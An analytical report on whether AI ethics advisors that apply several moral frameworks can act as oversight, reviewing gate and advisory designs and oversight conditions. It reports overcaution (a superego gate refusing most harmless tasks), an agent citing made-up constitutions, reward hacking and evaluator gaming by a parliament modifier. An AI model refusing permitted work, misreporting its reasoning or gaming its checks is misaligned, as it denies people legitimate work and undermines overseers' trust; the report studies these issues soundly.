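# Can an AI ethics advisor that reports several moral frameworks act as real oversight?

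## What a framework advisor does and what counts as oversight

A framework advisor is an AI model that judges a proposed action under several moral frameworks and reports the verdicts. A moral framework is a general theory of what makes actions right or wrong; the best known are utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics. The acting system, which proposes the action, may be a person or another AI. The verdicts may go to a human decision-maker, back to the acting system, or to software that can stop the action. Some proposals for AI agents include such an advisor as a safeguard, but whether it oversees the agent or only comments on it is an open question.

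Using several frameworks at once follows a wider movement in AI ethics. In *Navigating the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris and Dubljević (2025) trace and support a shift from single-theory approaches to pluralist ones. They argue that ethical problems in AI have many dimensions and that pluralism guards against failures such as reward hacking, where a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. They also grant that every pluralist model has limitations.

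### A waiting list under five frameworks

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule outpatient appointments. Some patients repeatedly miss their appointments, so slots go unused while other people wait. The agent proposes moving these patients to the end of the waiting list to fill more slots. Many of them miss appointments because they have no transport, but the agent's attendance records don't include reasons for absences.

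*MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning in AI models, using grading criteria by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Part of the test covers five frameworks, which Huang, Kwak and An (2026) adopted in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. The definitions of these frameworks apply to the waiting list roughly as follows.

Act utilitarianism, in Jeremy Bentham's version, holds that the right action is the one that produces the largest surplus of good over bad, counting the welfare of everyone affected equally. A utilitarian would weigh the earlier treatment of the patients who fill the slots against the worse health of those who drop to the end, and the proposal may well do more good than harm if enough people gain. But the theory ranks all the available actions, so the proposal also has to do better than alternatives such as a minibus or a phone call the day before.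 It will be compared with those only if somebody has suggested them.

A Kantian looks at the principle behind an action. People may act only on principles they could consistently will everyone to act on, and they must always treat people as ends in themselves, never merely as means. A Kantian would probably object that the hospital is using its stranded patients to improve its figures, though this depends largely on how the principle is worded. The proposal can be described as "people who fail to attend lose their turn" or as "people who cannot get to the hospital lose their turn", and the first is easier to will for everyone.

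In Aristotelian virtue ethics, the right action is what a person of good character would do, someone with the practical wisdom to see what matters morally in a particular situation. A fair and compassionate clinic manager would want to know why these patients do not turn up before doing anything to them. Such a manager would probably reject the proposal as it stands, more because no one has looked into the reasons than because of the reordering.

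Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Contractualists judge a principle by the strongest complaint that any one person could raise against it, and they do not add up complaints from different people. A patient without a car who might now never see a doctor has a stronger complaint than anyone who waits two weeks longer, so a contractualist would probably reject the rule even where the utilitarian sum favours it.

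David Gauthier's contractarianism sounds similar, but it derives morality from the rules that rational, self-interested people would agree to in a hypothetical bargain. Each person concedes only what is needed to reach agreement, and everyone ends up better off than they would without cooperation. Punctual patients would like the proposal. Patients without transport would refuse a rule that left them with nothing, but they might accept losing their place after turning down a lift. However, they have little to bargain with, and under this theory bargaining positions affect which rules are agreed.

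So the utilitarian may approve, the contractarian may approve on conditions, and the other three object with varying firmness. A competent defender of any of these theories could argue for a different reading. The set of five is also a convention. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of whether language models hold to a moral stance, used only utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology (the family of rule-based theories that includes Kant's). An advisor built on those three would leave out Scanlon's comparison of individual complaints, which is arguably the best argument the patients without transport have.

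### From a description to a verdict

A framework advisor starts from a description of the action. In an automated system, the obvious choice to write that description is the system taking the action. The scheduling agent might submit "reorder the waiting list by attendance record to reduce unused slots", which is true but leaves out the transport.

The model then judges the described action under each framework. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), a study of language models as moral assistants, includes test prompts that show how this can work. One requires the model to describe the consequences of each available action in no more than two sentences. Another supplies a moral value and requires the model to reason step by step to a precept that fits the scenario and would also apply to other scenarios, or to state that the value is irrelevant. For the waiting list, the value of fairness might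 yield the precept that a service should not ration care by a burden people cannot avoid. The precept is sound enough, but it affects the judgment only if the model has information about the transport or requests it.

Once it has the verdicts, the advisor can present them side by side, giving the hospital five short judgements with reasons, or combine them into one answer, such as an objection by three frameworks to two. The combined answer would depend heavily on the rule for combining the verdicts.

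Finally, the output goes to a person or to a gate, which is software that allows an action or holds it back. In an advisory design, the report informs a decision-maker who may ignore it. For example, the clinic manager may read the five verdicts and reorder the list anyway. The decision-maker doesn't have to be human. If the verdicts go back to the scheduling agent and the agent may proceed regardless, the design is still advisory. In a veto design, the advisor's verdict can stop the action. This includes designs that hold the action until a person releases it, because the objection alone stops the action, even if only temporarily.

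What counts as a good output depends on the design. *MoReBench* separates scenarios in which a model advises a human from scenarios in which the model itself must act. According to its instructions to the experts, advice may sometimes end with the trade-offs among several valid options, while a model that acts will more often need to give a definite answer. A gate needs a definite answer too, because it cannot act on a report that reasonable people disagree.

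### The conditions of oversight

The power to stop an action does not amount to oversight (a jammed door stops people too). For the rest, the best starting point is work on people who supervise AI systems. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin from its purpose, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

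- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with a broken stop button.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. A person whose mind wanders while watching an uneventful fleet of driverless cars may have lost it.
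- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly. A racist in charge of a university admissions system could meet the other conditions and use them to push down applicants of colour.

On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on context. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for an admissions tool it may be enough that someone can overrule its recommendations and report problems to the provider.

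The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, covers many of the same points. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the competence, training, authority and support they need.

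These duties do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), from the law firm, dates the amending law to 27 July 2026 and calls the postponement of the high-risk rules its most consequential change. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products.

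Sterz and colleagues take oversight to be supervision by at least one natural person, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that technology may support. Read literally, these definitions allow a framework advisor to be a tool that an overseer uses, like a warning light, but never the overseer. That would settle the question by definition, without teaching us anything about the advisor. It seems fairer to keep the conditions for oversight but not require that a human meet them. Oversight is then checking by a party that can see the facts, is independent of what it checks, judges reliably, can change the outcome, and answers for its judgement.

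Access to the facts and power over the outcome are also called epistemic access and causal power, and Article 14 has counterparts to both. In the waiting-list case, the advisor has access if it can find out why patients miss appointments, either by asking or by seeing more than the agent's own description. It has power if its objection can keep the list as it is. Both take time, and a verdict that arrives after the hospital has reordered the list is no check on that decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a human reviewer needs time to assess the evidence, as well as usable evidence, authority and a means of changing the outcome, and treats approval without these as largely a formality.

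This report adds reliability to the four conditions, though Article 26 of the Act already requires competence. Sterz and colleagues considered competence but left it out of their definition, because a competent overseer is just more likely to gain the knowledge and keep the self-control that the definition already covers. That is reasonable for a person, but a model can have every relevant fact in its prompt and still judge badly. Gaube and colleagues, writing about human monitors, distinguish between a cue being available, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly. This distinction is useful for the advisor too. If the hospital added a note about bus routes to the file, the advisor might overlook it or read it as an excuse. Reliability therefore includes moral sensitivity, which is the ability to notice which facts matter morally when nobody has pointed them out. It also includes avoiding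 false alarms, which are objections to acceptable actions. An advisor that objected to every change in the list would catch the bad ones but would be useless for telling them apart from the acceptable ones.

For an AI advisor, reliability also takes the place of self-control. A model does not get bored or tired, and the closest equivalent to the lapses these cause in people is probably a verdict that changes when someone rewords the case. *Incoherent by Design?* tests for this kind of failure by varying the prompt while keeping the underlying moral tension the same.

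Independence stands in for fitting intentions here because it is hard to establish what a model intends, if anything, and easier to find out whether it has the same objective or sources as the system it checks. Sterz and colleagues discuss the human versions of these problems. A personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and also guard against unfair selection has a conflict of roles. A judge who has seen a machine's high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the evidence that agrees with it. In the hospital, an advisor tuned to the target for filled slots would have the manager's conflict, and an advisor that reads only the agent's summary would be open to the judge's bias. Using the same underlying model for both jobs, with a different prompt, risks giving them the same blind spots. One remedy that Sterz and colleagues mention is for the overseer to form a view before seeing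 the machine's output. An advisor could likewise receive the patients' circumstances before the agent's proposal. Article 14 requires something close to independence in one special case, remote biometric identification, where two competent people must as a rule separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An independent checker can still have bad aims, so independence is not a full substitute for fitting intentions.

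Sterz and colleagues count accountability, the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, among the circumstances that can help or hinder an overseer. It may make overseers more attentive, but it may also discourage them from overriding a system if they have to file a report each time. When software does the checking, accountability has to be a separate requirement. Patients or a court can question a human overseer afterwards. A model can also produce an explanation on request, but it faces no consequences if the explanation is bad, so some person or institution has to answer for it. That person or institution also needs to know the facts and have the power to act. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than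 participants who had one.

A checker that fails these conditions can do more harm than having no checker. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers may create an illusion of control. For example, a hospital with five favourable verdicts on file may examine its own waiting list less carefully.

### The hospital precedent and three positions

The closest human precedent for a framework advisor is the hospital ethics consultant, who brings moral analysis to one concrete proposal and leaves the final decision to others. In ethics consultation, an ethicist or a committee helps staff, patients and families with a contested decision, such as whether to continue a treatment. Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi (2018), in *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, describe the service as well established in North America and increasingly common in Europe, with no consensus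 on how far the consultant should go. In ethics facilitation, the consultant sets out the range of ethically acceptable options and leaves the choice to the parties. On a rival model, closer to that of a medical specialist, the consultant recommends a course of action, though Gasparetto and colleagues insist that recommending is not ordering or deciding. Unlike a framework advisor, a consultant can also question the patient directly, for instance about why she missed three appointments.

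There are three main positions on framework advisors. The first is that an advisor should be able to block actions, because a warning protects nobody if the acting system is free to ignore it. The second is that it should only inform people, because they disagree about morality and have to answer for the choice themselves. The third, sceptical position is that neither design counts as oversight, because a model that judges a description of an action lacks the facts, independence or accountability that real oversight requires.

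## The case for letting the advisor block actions

Supporters of a veto usually start with speed. The scheduling agent could move several hundred patients down the waiting list in a few seconds at night, and the clinic manager wouldn't see a report until morning. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, argue that relying on human oversight does not scale, because many systems have to decide in real time with nobody available to ask. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, expect a panel of AI delegates to judge an output almost instantly, fast enough to restrain a system that had turned against its operators. They add that operators can use such a panel more freely than a human one because it costs far less. A hospital could then check every change to the list instead of a sample.

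Speed alone would justify a much simpler gate, such as a list of forbidden commands. The argument for using several moral frameworks rests on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which framework is correct rather than about the facts. An advisor built on act utilitarianism alone, for example, would give no special weight to the fact that the burdens of the reordering fall on people without cars. Ouwerx and colleagues also think several frameworks are harder to game, since an agent that has learned to satisfy one evaluator still has to satisfy the others.

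A check before the action can also prevent harm that an audit would only find afterwards. Delaying the reordering for a day leaves the hospital with a few empty slots, but a patient who gets sicker at the end of the list cannot regain those months. Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, point out that steps which look harmless one at a time can add up to something harmful, so they want the check to run while the agent is still planning. This argument depends on waiting being the safe choice, which it often isn't in an emergency.

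### A ban on immoral moves in text games

Some of the best evidence for a ban over milder pressure comes from a 2021 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* used 25 text adventure games, in which a player types commands and reads what happens. Annotators spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code, marking morally relevant events and grading them from 1 to 3. They marked an event if it was relevant under at least one of several moral traditions, including utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics.

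The player was a learning program that gives each possible command a value, roughly the expected gain in score. The researchers added an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgements. If the model's immorality score for a command passed a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the command's value, which in effect banned it. Harm to others, added up by severity over an episode, fell on average from 3.13 to 1.90, a drop of 39% (the paper's text gives 64%, which its table does not support). Progress through the games hardly changed, at 3.64% of the available score against 3.68%.

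Two of their comparisons favour a hard block. A graded penalty, proportional to the conscience's score, only brought harm down to 2.42. The researchers also replaced the language model with the annotators' own labels, a judge that was right by definition. With that judge, the hard block cut harm to 0.13, while a penalty on the reward during training cut it only to 1.26. An agent that is only penalised for a bad act will sometimes still commit it, although a larger penalty might have reduced harm further. This matters for the design by Dubey and colleagues, in which a language model scores actions under five ethical approaches and the combined scores become a training reward, so the system can steer the agent but cannot block its actions.

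Another comparison gives some support to using more than one theory. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the everyday conscience with a model trained on utilitarian judgements, total harm was higher, at 2.44, but the figure for the gravest acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040. The two models apparently missed different harmful acts. However, these numbers are small, and the researchers left combining the models for future work.

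I would give little weight to the claim that the ban did not hurt performance, because these agents played poorly. The expert walkthroughs that finished the games scored 14.12 for harm, so a competent player's performance may suffer much more under a ban. The conscience also received only the word "I" followed by the command, without the surrounding situation, so its input for taking a lamp was the same whoever owned the lamp. The equivalent input for the hospital would be "I reorder the list". Hendrycks and colleagues strongly discourage using their moral labels in deployed systems.

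### A parliament of models

Ouwerx and colleagues wanted several voices instead of the artificial conscience's one. They took the idea from the "moral parliament" of philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, an imagined chamber in which delegates for different moral theories debate and vote. In an Automated Parliament, the delegates are AI systems, each made of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores any answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the theory.

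In their example, twenty people are stranded on an island with limited food. The deontologist's generator proposes equal shares, the utilitarian's proposes shares based on what each person contributes, and the virtue ethicist's gives priority to those in need. The other delegates then amend each answer in turn. The utilitarian changes "equal shares" to shares based on stated calorie needs, and the virtue ethicist adds that people must not lie about their needs. Every evaluator then scores every amended answer. The system weights each score by the designers' confidence in that evaluator's theory and picks the answer with the highest total.

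The modifiers learn from these scores. They earn reward for fitting their own theory, for scoring well with the chamber as a whole, and for producing the leading answer. They get the last reward only if their own evaluator scores the answer high enough. Otherwise, a modifier could win by dropping its theory and writing whatever the other evaluators score highly. Ouwerx and colleagues worry that a modifier with full editing rights would delete a rival's answer and start again.

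The researchers built only the evaluators. They gave three chatbots (Claude, Bard and ChatGPT) 40 questions and answers with human scores under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then had them score 20 more. Error was the squared difference from the human scores, summed over all 60. The totals were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78, compared with 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6 for the same chatbots in the baseline condition, an average reduction of 57%.

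However, the baseline was weak because those chatbots received no examples and had to give a single score for all three theories. One test item is the claim that lying is wrong even when it hurts nobody, and the human scores for it are 1, 0.1 and 0.8. The best possible single score is about 0.63, which still leaves an error of 0.45 on that item alone. So some of the improvement comes from allowing three scores and some presumably from the examples, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. Even the improved scores are typically off by 0.22 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a gate with a cut-off somewhere in the middle.

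It's also unclear whether faithful delegates are easy to make. *MoralReason* (2025) describes an attempt to train a small language model to reason from one theory at a time. Training for utilitarianism worked so well that the scores for deontology and virtue ethics fell to 0.014 and 0.022. Training for deontology also worked. Training for virtue ethics did not improve on the model's starting score of 0.586, possibly because the model already leaned that way. A parliament with two committed delegates and one that holds the model's default opinions would not have the balance its designers intended.

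As described, the parliament chooses an answer and does not block anything. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 beats one that scores 0.55 from all three delegates, so one delegate's strong objection can be outvoted. To block actions, the parliament would need a minimum score or a "do nothing" option.

### Stakeholders' norms as arguments

*The Jiminy Advisor*, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues, describes an advisor that uses arguments instead of scores. It holds a set of norms for each stakeholder, and different stakeholders may reason from different moral theories. A norm can create an obligation, a permission or an "institutional fact", a classification such as what counts as a missed appointment. All stakeholders share the same plain facts. If the norms cannot all be satisfied, the advisor tries to resolve the dilemma at four levels in turn.

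Suppose that the stakeholders in the waiting-list case are the hospital's management, a patients' group and the social work department. The check might run like this:

1. The advisor works out what each stakeholder's norms require on their own. Management has a rule that patients who miss three appointments go to the end of the list. The patients' group holds that nobody should lose care because of a burden they cannot avoid. These conflict.
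2. It puts all the arguments together, so that one can defeat another, but each argument still uses the norms of a single stakeholder. Neither argument outranks the other, so the dilemma remains.
3. It pools the norms themselves, so that one argument can draw on several stakeholders. The social workers classify an absence for lack of transport as a cancellation by the hospital. Management has a second rule, that patients keep their place when the hospital cancels. Together these norms imply that the patients keep their place, which neither set implies alone. If the cancellation rule outranks the attendance rule, the dilemma is over and the advisor rejects the reordering.
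4. Had the dilemma survived, the advisor would have applied its own built-in priorities about which stakeholder is most competent in this context.

I find this the most attractive of the designs on paper, because the third level can find a solution that no stakeholder proposed. But it depends on having the right inputs. If the shared facts omit the transport problem, even the patients' group has no argument against the plan, and it passes at the first level. If the social workers never wrote down their norm, the case goes to the fourth level, where a hospital might well have ranked management as most competent on scheduling. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) found a similar dependence in a system where language models debate contested questions. The value system they assigned to the adjudicator determined the overall course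 of the debate.

Jiminy can veto actions if engineers attach it to an agent with no moral reasoning of its own. It then works as a governor that labels actions and keeps the agent away from the unethical ones. If the agent does reason morally, Jiminy's output feeds into that reasoning as advice. Liao and colleagues present this as a conceptual framework and say that the shortcomings of any such approach are still difficult to evaluate.

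### Gates for working agents

Watson and colleagues built and measured a gate, which they call a superego agent, after Freud's term for the internal moral overseer. It checks an "inner agent's" plan before any step takes effect, then allows the step, blocks it, changes it or asks the user. Users choose the rule sets it applies, called constitutions, such as a vegan diet, Jewish dietary law or a company's code of ethics. They also set how strictly each one applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). A set of basic rules, the "universal ethical floor", applies whatever the user picks. None of the example constitutions is a moral theory, although in principle someone could write one that is.

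The benchmark tests used only the floor. On HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers, the attack success rate fell from 9.1% to 2.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the inner agent, and from 0.7% to one case in 4,000 with GPT-4o. On AgentHarm, which tests agents that carry out tasks, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 52.6% to 99.4% with Gemini and from 72% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.

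These figures are much less impressive once false alarms are counted. At first the system also refused about 75% of the harmless tasks with Gemini, against 5% without the superego, and 52.3% with Claude, against 2.3%. Few clinics would keep using a system that refused so many harmless tasks. Watson and colleagues then rewrote the floor in ordinary language. They told the superego to judge whether the agent should do something rather than whether it could, to assume that users may use the accounts they have access to, and to stop treating automation as harmful in itself. With Claude, the revised system refused 2.27% of harmless tasks, the same as without a superego, and 96.6% of harmful ones. The perfect score came from a version that raised far more false alarms, so the fairer result is the rise from 72% to 96.6%, which is still a substantial gain with no measured increase in false alarms.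 For Gemini, the last reported rate of false alarms is about 50%.

In one harmful task that got through, the inner agent was to check a clinic doctor's emails for people asking for illegitimate prescriptions and confirm the ones who had paid. The superego treated this as fraud prevention, perhaps because it had no information that the inner agent could send emails. Another failure matters more for a design with several frameworks. When the researchers loaded 28 constitutions at once to plan a picnic, the inner agent used only a few of them and justified its choices with "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that nobody had written. If a framework advisor did the same, its report would contain moral reasoning unrelated to the standards it was supposed to apply.

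A more recent design replaces part of the language model's judgement with formal logic. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) separates the pursuit of a goal from the moral limits on it. A moral module holds rules about which kinds of fact are reasons for which kinds of action, along with a ranking for when they conflict. It uses these to derive which kinds of action are permissible. The agent chooses the permissible action that best serves its goal, and a guard blocks any action that is not permissible. A "moral advisor" outside the system, who may be a human overseer or an expert committee, corrects the rules and has the final say. The rules refer to reasons rather than named moral theories, so the designers do not have to decide which theory is true.

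Jahn and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the chatbot cannot pass it on to the emergency services, and it does nothing. Afterwards the moral advisor objects, and the system gains a rule to report foreseeable harm, ranked above privacy. Jahn and colleagues use the example to show that people can correct the system. But it also shows a check on the chatbot's actions preventing a rescue. Supporters of a veto object to later review because, as in this example, the correction comes after the event.

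In the next version, the patient adds a request not to intervene. Now the rule about reporting harm conflicts with the rule about following wishes, and no ranking of the rules decides between them. The moral module permits both courses, which leaves the hardest choice to the agent it is meant to restrain, and the agent may choose with its own goal in mind. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations and plan to measure how much performance is lost, how reliable the limits are and how well the system learns from real overseers.

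*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) puts the moral considerations inside the agent's own planning and execution instead of in a separate advisor. A rescue robot on its way to one victim might stop to help others, and moral frameworks may differ on when that is justified. An agent built this way can respond to facts that turn up during the task, but it is checking itself, so the check is not independent.

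None of these designers uses the five conditions of oversight as a checklist, though some of their claims correspond to them:

| Design | What stops an action | Who can override | Conditions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial conscience (Hendrycks and colleagues) | An immorality score above the threshold | Nobody during play | Power over the outcome |
| Automated Parliament (Ouwerx and colleagues) | Nothing directly; the answer with the lower total loses | Nobody; designers set the weights | Independence and reliability, with power as an aim |
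| Jiminy advisor (Liao and colleagues) | As governor, an "unethical" label | Nobody at the time; designers set the final priorities | Power as governor, part of accountability |
| Superego agent (Watson and colleagues) | A breach of the floor or of a chosen constitution | The user, if asked, but not on the floor | Access to the facts, independence, power, reliability |
| GRACE (Jahn and colleagues) | An action outside the permitted kinds | The moral advisor, by correcting the rules | Independence, power, part of accountability |

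"Part of accountability" means that the system keeps a record of how it reached each decision. Jiminy's users can look up which stakeholder supported a decision, and GRACE's users can look up which rule applied and dispute it. But a record doesn't make any person answerable for the decision, and only GRACE gives someone outside the system the final say. The superego also has less access to the facts than claimed, because it reads only the inner agent's plans and reasoning. In the hospital, it would detect the missing transport only if the scheduling agent had found out and written it down.

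### Invented cases and labelled answers

Critics can object that the results were measured on invented cases, labelled in advance with the right answer. A gate could also do very well at catching requests to commit fraud but be useless at catching a scheduling change that happens to hurt people without cars, which is much harder to recognise.

Watson and colleagues argue that most of the apparent false alarms they reviewed were correct refusals of tasks wrongly labelled harmless. Of 19 such refusals, they judged 11 appropriate, 3 debatable and 5 mistaken. The tasks included downloading YouTube videos and reposting them, and publishing a fake image of a public figure supporting a charity.

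I think they have a point about those tasks, but the reply casts doubt on their headline result. They were grading their own system, and they later revised it until it refused only 2.27% of the harmless tasks. If there are as many harmless tasks as harmful ones (176), that is about four refusals, so at least seven of the eleven they had called appropriate must have disappeared. Either those refusals were less appropriate than they had said, or the revision made the gate worse to match the labels. They also question the label on a harmful task that the gate let through, a blog post accusing a company of spying, because the user might have had evidence. Designers can explain away many of their system's errors if they can dispute the labels on both harmless and harmful tasks.

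A better defence is that labels let us compare having a gate with having none. AgentHarm has faults, but Claude on its own carried out tasks that the superego stopped. The text games test a little more, because the agent meets moral situations while pursuing a goal and the game determines the consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues use the label "immoral" to mean only that an act has something bad about it, which other considerations might outweigh. Watson and colleagues accept that real use is far more varied than any benchmark and that good scores can create false confidence.

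More detailed labels do not remove the problem. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that a bare yes or no leaves out the context and theory that accountability requires. They trained a system to name the moral theory that best fits a case, and it was right on 88.89% of 450 cases. But that score again measures agreement with labels, and where the researchers could not find enough real cases for a theory, they had a language model write more.

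## The case for an advisor that only informs people

Whoever builds a gate has to decide in advance which actions are wrong. Supporters of an advisor that only informs people doubt that anyone has the standing to decide that for everybody. A utilitarian and a contractualist can agree on every fact about the waiting list and still disagree about the reordering. The gate's designers have to choose a side or a rule for weighing the sides, and a clinic manager who rejects the result can only obey it or find a way round it. If the advisor only reports, the choice stays with a person whom patients can question afterwards.

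Mistaken advice can also do less damage than a mistaken block. If the privacy rule that kept Jahn and colleagues' therapy chatbot from reporting a threat had only produced a warning, a person reading it could have called the emergency services. Supporters of a veto can rightly reply that a person could also override a correct warning and let a bad action through. So the case for advice depends on people making better decisions with the report than without it, and better decisions than a veto alone would produce.

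Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argue against leaving moral decisions to machines. They note that people disagree about which moral theory to build in, and that designers make errors. A machine with fixed values would also preserve the moral views of the time it was programmed, and they cite nineteenth-century views on slavery and the role of women as examples. Finally, people who only obey the machine would lose practice in moral reasoning. Their further objection that a computer can only go by features somebody specified ahead of time is weaker now, because a current language model can raise considerations that nobody listed. But the worry about lost practice grows as the models improve, because people then have more reason to defer to them.

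### An advisor that works from the user's own values

The best-known design of this kind is the artificial moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They start from small everyday failures, such as someone who cares about recycling but doesn't know what an empty cup is made of or where to throw it away. People lack the time and information to live up to their own principles, bias distorts their judgements, and they often fail to act on the judgements they do reach. The proposed software would take a person's moral criteria, collect the relevant facts and identify the option that best fits those criteria.

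Giubilini and Savulescu adapt the idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth. In Firth's theory, a moral statement is roughly a claim about how an ideal observer would react, for example with approval. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture and use them all at once. It is consistent, has no personal stake and has no emotions that affect its judgement, but is otherwise like an ordinary person. Critics objected that no human being fits this description, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer.

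Unlike Firth, they make the advice relative to the user, in the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". One reason is that a real system cannot collect every fact, so it needs a test for which facts matter morally, and people with different moral views would choose different tests. The other is that this respects users' autonomy, because the advice serves goals they already have and they may reject it. Users who cannot state their principles could answer a series of questions from which the software works out rules, or they could choose a version that experts have prepared, such as a Catholic one. The advisor could also rank several options by how well they fit the user's principles.

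Giubilini and Savulescu want some fixed limits, which a panel of moral experts would help set. For example, the advisor would never recommend killing or stealing. They admit that this rule would be wrong in rare cases, such as when killing an attacker would save others, but a person who knows the rule has exceptions and remains free to decide is no worse off than without the advisor. A gate that enforced the same rule could stop that person from saving the others, so a crude rule is much safer in an advisory design.

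They also expect the advice to change people's minds. A committed utilitarian who learns that she should give away half her income might decide to give a third instead, or she might conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements "reflective equilibrium".

Relying on the user's values, however, is a serious weakness for oversight, because the check is then not independent of the person being checked. The user's values also determine which facts the software looks for. A clinic manager who had told it that care should not depend on wealth would probably hear about the missing transport, but one who had told it that patients must keep their appointments might get a confident endorsement of the reordering. A framework advisor does better here because it reports the verdicts of theories the manager does not hold.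 *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, a paper on personalised moral assistants, adds that people's values often change and that people do not always recognise their own values.

### Questions instead of verdicts

Lara and Deckers prefer advice to obedience, but they think the artificial moral advisor leaves its user too passive. Once she has entered her values, she can only accept or reject its recommendations, and she need not understand how they follow from those values. If the software stopped working, she might make no better decisions than she did before using it. She may also question her values less, because she thinks a reliable machine has endorsed the decisions she bases on them.

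Their alternative, the Socratic assistant, asks the user to propose an answer first and then tests it with questions, without giving a verdict on the action. In the waiting-list case, it might ask the manager what evidence she has that these patients do not value their appointments. It might also ask whether "missed" includes someone who rang to say the bus had not come, and whether she would apply the rule to a patient who was in intensive care that day. It would tell her how the main ethical theories treat the issue and where she departs from common opinion. It could also warn her that she is short of sleep. She makes the final decision, and the assistant can then help her carry it out.

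Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, developed the idea into a system called SocrAI and added practice in imagining how other people think and feel. SocrAI would assess the quality of the user's reasoning but should stay neutral about the conclusion. *AI Moral Enhancement*, a discussion of the proposal, notes that checking whether a judgement is ethically plausible already brings in some moral content. Lara concedes that many users will find the questioning unpleasant and that it will suit people who already value an examined life. A manager with several hundred changes to approve may not want to go through it.

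A clear advantage of the Socratic design as a check is that the user must respond to get through it. But a manager who gives tidy answers could still go ahead with a bad plan, and there would be no record of any objection.

### Two panels and thirty-two ventilators

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, a system closer to a framework advisor, in which a language model plays several personas, each with a moral theory or a stakeholder's point of view. A text file gives each persona its principles, its typical questions, its criteria for deciding and the arguments it should avoid. The personas make opening statements, reply to one another and vote by secret ballot with reasons. The program saves every prompt, speech and vote. OpenAI's o3 model played all the personas.

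The test case was a fictional health region in England that expects 58 adults to need ventilators within 72 hours and has 32 machines. The panel had to recommend one of four rules:

- Reallocation: patients with the best chance of short-term survival get the ventilators. Staff reassess them every 48 hours and may move a ventilator from someone who is deteriorating to someone else.
- Tie-break lottery: patients are again ranked by prognosis, and a lottery settles ties for the last machine. People from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff get an extra ticket.
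- One-shot allocation: the initial prognosis decides, and patients keep their ventilators unless they die or treatment becomes futile.
- Essential workers: this works like reallocation, with an extra point for health and infrastructure workers.

Zohny ran the debate twice, with six personas each time. The scenario, the options and four of the personas stayed the same. In the second run, a Kantian and a legal adviser replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, whose approach stresses relationships and vulnerability.

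| Persona | Vote in the first panel | Vote in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reallocation | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reallocation | Tie-break lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | One-shot allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | Not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | Not on the panel |
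| Kantian | Not on the panel | One-shot allocation |
| Legal adviser | Not on the panel | Tie-break lottery |

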